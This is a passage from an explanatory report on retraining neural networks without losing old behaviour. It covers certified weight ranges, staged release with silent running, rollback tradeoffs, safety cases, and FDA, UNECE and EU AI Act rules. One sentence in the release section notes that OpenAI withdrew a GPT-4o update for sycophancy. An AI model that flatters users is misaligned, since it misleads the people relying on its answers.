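The search alternates between adjusting the ranges and adjusting λ. λ rises while the box exceeds the limit and falls when the box is within it. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search uses the probability of the correct class as a smooth substitute, but the final certificate uses accuracy itself.

During later training, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of that range. If the owner wants to protect several tasks, the weights must stay where those tasks' boxes overlap. If a second task in the one-weight example allowed 1.5 to 3, only 1.5 to 2.4 would remain. After enough tasks, the boxes may no longer overlap, and learning then has to stop unless the owner has kept old examples from which to calculate a new box.

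### The correction for a finite sample

An owner can measure φ only on a sample, whereas the definition concerns every input that the old task could produce. If φ lies between 0 and 1, the measured worst-case average over N examples has to satisfy

measured average ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

for the guarantee to hold with confidence 1 − β. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.039. To guarantee 90% accuracy, the network must therefore get at least 93.9% of the sample right in the worst case. With 10,000 examples, 91.2% is enough.

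This correction assumes that the examples are independent and that nobody used them to choose the box. The paper calls for held-out examples, but its published algorithm uses the same dataset for training and for calculating the box. The program also saves several boxes, and an engineer who tests ten and picks one has to divide β by ten, which raises the allowance for 1,000 examples from 3.9 to 5.1 points.

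### What the restriction costs

The experiments certified different parts of the networks, which matters for how far the results extend:

- **Handwritten digits (MNIST):** the whole of a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer.
- **Photographs (CIFAR-10):** only the classifier on top of a ResNet-18, whose other layers stayed fixed after the first task.
- **Text:** only a linear layer that classified the fixed numerical outputs, or embeddings, of large language models.

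In one MNIST test, the network was trained to recognise two digits and then two more, while the box protected the first pair. The box preserved the old task by preventing the network from learning the new one. The network classified only 20% of the new digits' images correctly, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four digits.

The size of the box was part of the problem, because the search tended to widen the ranges of weights that hardly mattered and leave the important weights almost fixed. The boxes most useful for the next task therefore appeared early in the search, before the largest ones. In the two-weight example, the engineer could let one weight move by 0.2 and fix the other, which is better if the next task only requires changing the first.

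The researchers therefore tried keeping some weights fixed and letting the rest change more. When they chose the fixed weights using old data, accuracy on the new digits rose to 39%. When they used a few examples of the new digits and kept 82.5% of the weights fixed, it reached 73%. Accuracy at that setting varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points. The gain to 73% depends on having examples of the next task in advance, which an owner might have for a planned new language but not for an unforeseen attack.

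On CIFAR-10, the method was competitive with established methods for limiting forgetting. It was consistently more accurate than them when the task (telling animals from vehicles) stayed the same and only the kinds of animal and vehicle changed. Its certified accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved in practice, which is unsurprising for a worst-case figure. Learning to tell a growing number of classes apart remained very difficult for every method.

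For text, the researchers trained the linear layer to detect hateful comments in one dataset, certified a box, and then updated the layer on five other datasets. The restriction sometimes reduced accuracy slightly on the new data, but in some cases the restricted layer matched or beat an unrestricted comparison model. Results were similar when they moved a classifier of positive and negative reviews from English to other languages. This is useful for moderation systems built this way, but the guarantee covers only a small classifier, and the experiments don't show how to keep a language model's own written answers unchanged after fine-tuning.

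Certifying whole deep networks is harder because small ranges in the weights compound from layer to layer. If each of ten layers multiplied its input by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, an input of 1 could become anything from 0.35 to 2.59. Interval propagation also overestimates the ranges. As a result of both, the search may leave the early layers almost no room to change. Computing time is less of an obstacle. Learning two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to calculate the box, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

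### Protecting properties that are already proved

*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) protects properties that a verifier has already proved, such as a rule that must hold for every input in some region, whereas the boxes protect average accuracy. The certificate stores a range for each unit in each layer, like the ranges that Cheng and Yan reuse.

During retraining, the program samples up to about ten inputs from the region each certificate covers and adds them to the training data, labelled with the old network's answers. It also adds a penalty for moving weights further than the certificates allow. If a certificate still breaks, the program adjusts the stored ranges where it can and changes the weights until the property holds again.

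The method also works when the network gains new units. These can receive values from old units but cannot send any back, so the old calculations stay the same. In one example, a network that recognised the digits 0 and 1 had certificates for 25 images, each covering every alteration of up to 0.01 per pixel. For one image of a 1, the certificate guaranteed a score of at least 2.58 for "1" and at most −3.45 for "0". When the update adds the digits 2 and 3, their scores must also stay below 2.58 on that image, which needs a separate proof because the old certificate has no ranges for them.

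Pham and Sun report that their method kept all the verified properties in every model they trained, on aircraft, digit, photograph and census data, while existing methods often lost some. They describe task accuracy as often high, so preserving the proofs may sometimes limit learning. Their approach gives a stronger guarantee than a box calculated in advance because it covers every input in the protected regions. But the program has to check the certificates during each update, while a certified box only requires keeping the weights inside it.

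### What "safe" covers

*Provably Safe Model Updates* defines safety as keeping an average within a limit. Suppose the old version gets 9,500 of 10,000 inputs right and the certificate guarantees 90% accuracy on them. An update within the box could correct all 500 old errors and introduce 1,000 new ones, making a tenth of all inputs negative flips. Even a guarantee of 95%, the old version's accuracy, would allow 500 negative flips.

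φ does not have to measure accuracy. An owner could certify the rate of negative flips directly by setting φ to 1 for each negative flip and 0 otherwise. If no parameter setting in the box could break any of 10,000 fresh examples that the old version got right, then with 95% confidence, every later update in the box would break fewer than about 0.03% of such examples. Such a strict requirement would probably leave a very small box and little room to learn.

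Neither version of the guarantee covers inputs unlike the old data. In the one-weight model, for example, x = 0.45 is not one of the listed inputs. Its score is −0.55 with the original weight of 1 and 0.08 with the certified weight of 2.4, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs altered by an attacker unless φ includes them. With a weight of 1, an attacker has to raise x from 0.4 to above 1 to get a "yes", but with a weight of 2.4, raising it to 0.42 is enough. The certified update keeps both required answers but makes one of them much easier to attack. An owner could include altered inputs in φ by propagating ranges for the inputs and weights together, but the bounds would be looser and the certified box smaller.

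## Deciding whether to release the new version

Tests, proofs and certificates all leave some inputs unchecked, so an owner has to decide on a release without complete evidence. Releasing the new version in stages can supply some of the missing evidence, provided that the owner keeps the old version ready to restore.

### A release sequence

Suppose a large group of hospitals uses a network to flag X-rays that show a misplaced feeding tube. It misses too many of them on images from a new model of X-ray machine, so engineers have retrained it. The group could then proceed as follows:

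1. Write down the fault that the update should correct and the behaviour it should preserve.
2. Set the acceptance limits.
3. Compare the two versions on stored images, with fresh attacks and formal proofs where these are relevant.
4. Run the new version silently beside the old one on live images, while staff see only the old version's answers.
5. Let the new version answer for a small share of patients.
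6. Widen the release and keep monitoring, with the old version ready to return.

Each behaviour that an update should preserve needs a test that would reveal its loss. Listing these behaviours can therefore show which tests are missing before anyone runs one. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

Setting the limits can show that the planned tests are too small. The group might allow the new version to miss at most 0.5% of the misplaced tubes that the old one caught. If the regression set has only 200 such images, even a test with no losses leaves an upper limit of about 1.5% on the true loss rate. The group would need about 600 images without a loss, and it is better to learn this before seeing results that make a looser limit tempting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also wants the criteria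 settled in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer commits to recording any change that fails the criteria and not implementing it.

The comparisons in step 3 show whether the new version meets the limits, but only on inputs that somebody has collected, generated or described. Silent running tests the new version on live inputs, including kinds that nobody thought to collect. It can also expose faults in the connection between the network and the rest of the system, such as live images arriving at a different resolution from the stored ones. If the hospitals take 10,000 X-rays a day and the two versions disagree on 1% of them, two weeks of silent running produces 1,400 images for radiologists to check.

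Silent running can't show what happens when somebody acts on the new version's answers. A new steering network that aims one centimetre too far left at every step looks almost right while the old network keeps returning the car to the centre of the lane. If the new network controlled the car and never corrected the error, the car would be half a metre off after 50 steps. A language-model agent has a similar problem, because its later inputs depend on its earlier actions. Engineers have to block those actions during silent running so that the old and new versions don't both send the user's email.

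A small release shows how the new version changes the way people work. For instance, radiologists might check unflagged images less carefully once it raises fewer false alarms. Monitoring after the full release can pick up faults that are too rare for a small release to reveal, or that affect only a few patients or one season. For this stage, the FDA suggests asking how a manufacturer will notice changes in particular groups of patients, and how it will track wrong diagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events.

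### How little a quiet day shows

Suppose the new version handles 500 of the 10,000 daily X-rays, and the update has introduced a fault that affects one image in 1,000. If the images are independent, the chance that a day passes without a failure is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

The first day is therefore more likely than not to pass without a failure, even though a full release would cause about ten failures a day. The table shows how long the group would have to wait for a 95% chance of at least one failure, and how much longer the wait would be if staff noticed only one failure in five.

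| Fault affects | Chance of a day without a failure | Days for a 95% chance of a failure | Days for a 95% chance that staff notice one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 image in 100 | 0.7% | less than 1 | 3 |
| 1 image in 1,000 | 61% | 6 | 30 |
| 1 image in 10,000 | 95% | 60 | 300 |

Even a failure that staff notice may not come from the update, since the old version made mistakes too. If the old version gets 1% of images wrong and the new one 1.1%, then on 500 images a day the group should expect about 5 errors from the old version and 5.5 from the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 163,000 images for each version. At 500 a day, this would take nearly 11 months.

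The comparison needs so many images because each version processes images from different patients. The group can avoid this by reversing the silent run, so that the old version processes the 500 images without showing its answers. Radiologists then need to check only the images for which the two versions' answers differ.

The 500 images also have to be typical of the rest. Images from one hospital might all lack the condition that triggers the fault. Choosing patients at random from every hospital deals with that problem, but it doesn't account for seasonal changes or for attackers, who may ignore a new version until everyone is using it.

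### When going back is also a risk

Being able to restore the old version is useful only if it can be done quickly. Engineers have to keep the old weights together with the settings and data formats they depend on, and should practise restoring them before the release. The FDA's suggested questions for manufacturers include whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version.

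If the update fixed a vulnerability, rolling back to the old version reintroduces it. The old version may then be at greater risk of attack than before, because attackers may have learned where to look from the announcement of the fix.

The owner can compare the two risks by estimating the harm per day. Let N be the number of ordinary requests, and r the share of them that the update broke minus the share that it corrected. Let A be the number of attempted attacks, and s_old and s_new the shares that succeed against each version. If an ordinary error costs c and a successful attack costs k, going back reduces the expected harm only when

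N · r · c > A · (s_old − s_new) · k.

Suppose an email assistant handles 10,000 ordinary requests a day, and an update adds errors on 0.1% of them, or ten a day. Attackers make 20 attempts a day, of which 12 (60%) succeed against the old version and 2 (10%) against the new one. Reverting to the old version would prevent ten ordinary errors a day but allow ten more successful attacks, so it makes sense only if an ordinary error does more harm than a successful attack.

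The number of attempted attacks is usually the least certain figure, but the owner may not need to know it precisely. If there could be anywhere from 2 to 200 attempts a day, going back to the old version would allow between 1 and 100 more successful attacks a day. An owner who is confident that an attack is at least 20 times as bad as an ordinary error should keep the new version, because even one more successful attack a day would outweigh the 10 ordinary errors avoided by going back. If an attack is only five times as bad, the answer depends on the number of attempts, and the owner should try to measure it.

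The same comparison applies to delay. The old version of the assistant stays in service while the new one runs silently, so two weeks of silent running would allow about 140 more successful attacks than an immediate full release. Because attacks are already under way, a shorter silent run may be safer.

The owner also has options between a full release and a full rollback. If the new errors are confined to one recognisable kind of request, the owner can send those requests to the old version and the rest to the new one. Alternatively, the owner can restore the old version with fewer permissions, so that an attacker gains less from the reopened vulnerability. Both options take some preparation, so it makes sense to decide before the release which to have ready.

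### Keeping part of a safety argument

For a safety-critical system, the owner may also need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Retraining can invalidate the safety case, because much of the evidence concerns the old weights. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2023) proposes a way to avoid rebuilding the whole argument each time. Transfer assurance takes its name from transfer learning, in which engineers keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only some of its layers.

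The proposal builds on AMLAS, the team's earlier process for producing safety cases for learned components. The six stages of AMLAS cover the scope of the safety argument, the component's requirements, its data, training, verification of the trained model, and deployment. According to Picardi and colleagues, current practice would require engineers to repeat all six after any retraining. With transfer assurance, engineers would repeat only some of them, in a three-part cycle.

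During initial development, the engineers produce the safety case, work out which of its assumptions could stop being true, and build monitors for those. For example, if a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, a monitor should detect other voices.

The second part begins when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to change the model. People who understand the safety case assess what the change affects. Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to make this assessment. The assessors may find that the model can stay as it is if the owner restricts where the system operates.

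In one example, a classifier has an accuracy of 0.87, and the safety case is based on the system encountering the relevant kind of object once every 10 hours. The classifier should then misclassify one of these objects about every 77 hours. If encounters become twice as frequent, the interval between errors falls to about 38 hours, even though the model hasn't changed. Restoring the old interval by retraining would require an accuracy of 0.935.

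The third part is the retraining, which the engineers plan so that as much of the safety argument as possible still holds. If they discover a new subclass of object, collect a small set of examples and relabel some old ones, they have to justify how they collected and labelled this data, update the evidence and assumptions in the safety case, and revise the monitors. But Picardi and colleagues think the engineers may not need new assurance work for the historic data or for the parts of the network they kept frozen.

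The argument about historic data seems sound if the data still represent current conditions. The argument about frozen layers is more limited. Evidence about what those layers compute remains valid, but changing the final layer alone can alter the answer to any input. Engineers would therefore still have to verify the whole network's outputs, including on cases the previous version answered correctly.

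Cheng and Yan's method for reusing formal proofs resembles transfer assurance, but it includes a calculation that shows whether each old step still holds. Transfer assurance has no equivalent calculation for the rest of a safety case, so it depends on the assessors' judgement. The paper that proposed it gives illustrative examples but no trial on a real update, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn in increments. There was also no guidance on when to collect more data, when to relabel and when to restrict the system's use.

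### US medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally has to make a new marketing submission if a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain future changes in advance. The plan describes each change, the methods and acceptance criteria for developing and testing it, and its benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

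A manufacturer will probably need a new submission if it makes a significant change that is not in the plan, or if it departs from the planned methods. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer carries out a planned retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different reference standard for the correct answers, so it needs a new submission. In another, a retrained patient monitor turns out to predict a crisis before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability because the plan did not include it.

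The guidance recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparing only with the last version would let small losses add up, as they could for the ImageNet models updated in sequence. Comparing only with the original would allow one update to undo the improvements from all the earlier ones.

Neither comparison explicitly requires a test on previously correct cases. The plan for the hypothetical patient monitor requires fewer false alarms and a sensitivity (the share of real crises it catches) within a fixed margin of the original's. If the old and new versions each catch 900 of 1,000 crises, the new one passes on sensitivity even if it misses 60 that the old one caught. The guidance comes closest to counting such losses in a question about communicating with patients and users, where the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will rerun stored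 patient data on the updated model and whether it plans to tell people if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way.

The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan would generally put the device in breach of US law. The FDA's current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes that fall outside the plan or fail its criteria still need a new submission.

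The legal definition of one type of learned device includes such a plan. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) formally placed this type in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, describes it as software that takes measurements from medical images and includes planned modifications in its design specifications. Manufacturers must describe the training data and the algorithm's limitations in detail. Because the regulation defines a category of product, it does not show how any company's plan has worked in practice.

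### Vehicle software and the EU's AI Act

*UN Regulation No 156*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2021), covers software updates to road vehicles in countries that apply it. It does not treat learned components separately, so it covers new weights like any other software. Zastrow (2021), a representative of the carmaker Stellantis, says the regulation aims to keep a vehicle's software compliant with its type approval, the official confirmation that a vehicle design meets the rules.

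The manufacturer first has to show that it has a sound system for managing updates. For each update, it must be able to determine whether the change affects a type approval, as itemis' *UNECE R156* explains. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. The manufacturer could therefore release a retrained perception network without a new assessment if it concludes that every approved property is unchanged. That conclusion is hard to justify because it is difficult to predict how a correction will affect the network's other behaviour. Regulators are still working on related rules, and in May 2026 a working group reviewed proposals on the continued validity of approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

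The regulation requires the manufacturer to record that an update has passed verification and validation, but does not expressly require a test on cases the earlier version handled correctly. It also requires that the vehicle can restore the earlier software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement protects against a faulty installation, but it does not require the vehicle to return to the earlier network if the new one installs correctly and performs worse.

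The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a new conformity assessment, which checks a system against the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning in service are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. This is similar to the FDA's change plan, which also covers systems that do not keep learning.

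Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. It does not expressly require them to compare the new version's answers with the old one's. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

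| Rules | What triggers a new assessment | Test on previously correct cases expressly required? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | A significant change outside the authorised plan, or one that departs from its methods or fails its criteria | No, though the guidance recommends comparing performance with the original and the last version |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects a type approval | No, though the update must pass verification and validation |
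| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | No, though testing must use thresholds set in advance |

A manufacturer can still bind itself to such a test. If the hospital group's supplier had an FDA-authorised plan that allowed the new version to miss at most 0.5% of the misplaced tubes that the old version caught, it could not release a version that missed 2% under that plan, no matter how much the average accuracy had improved.
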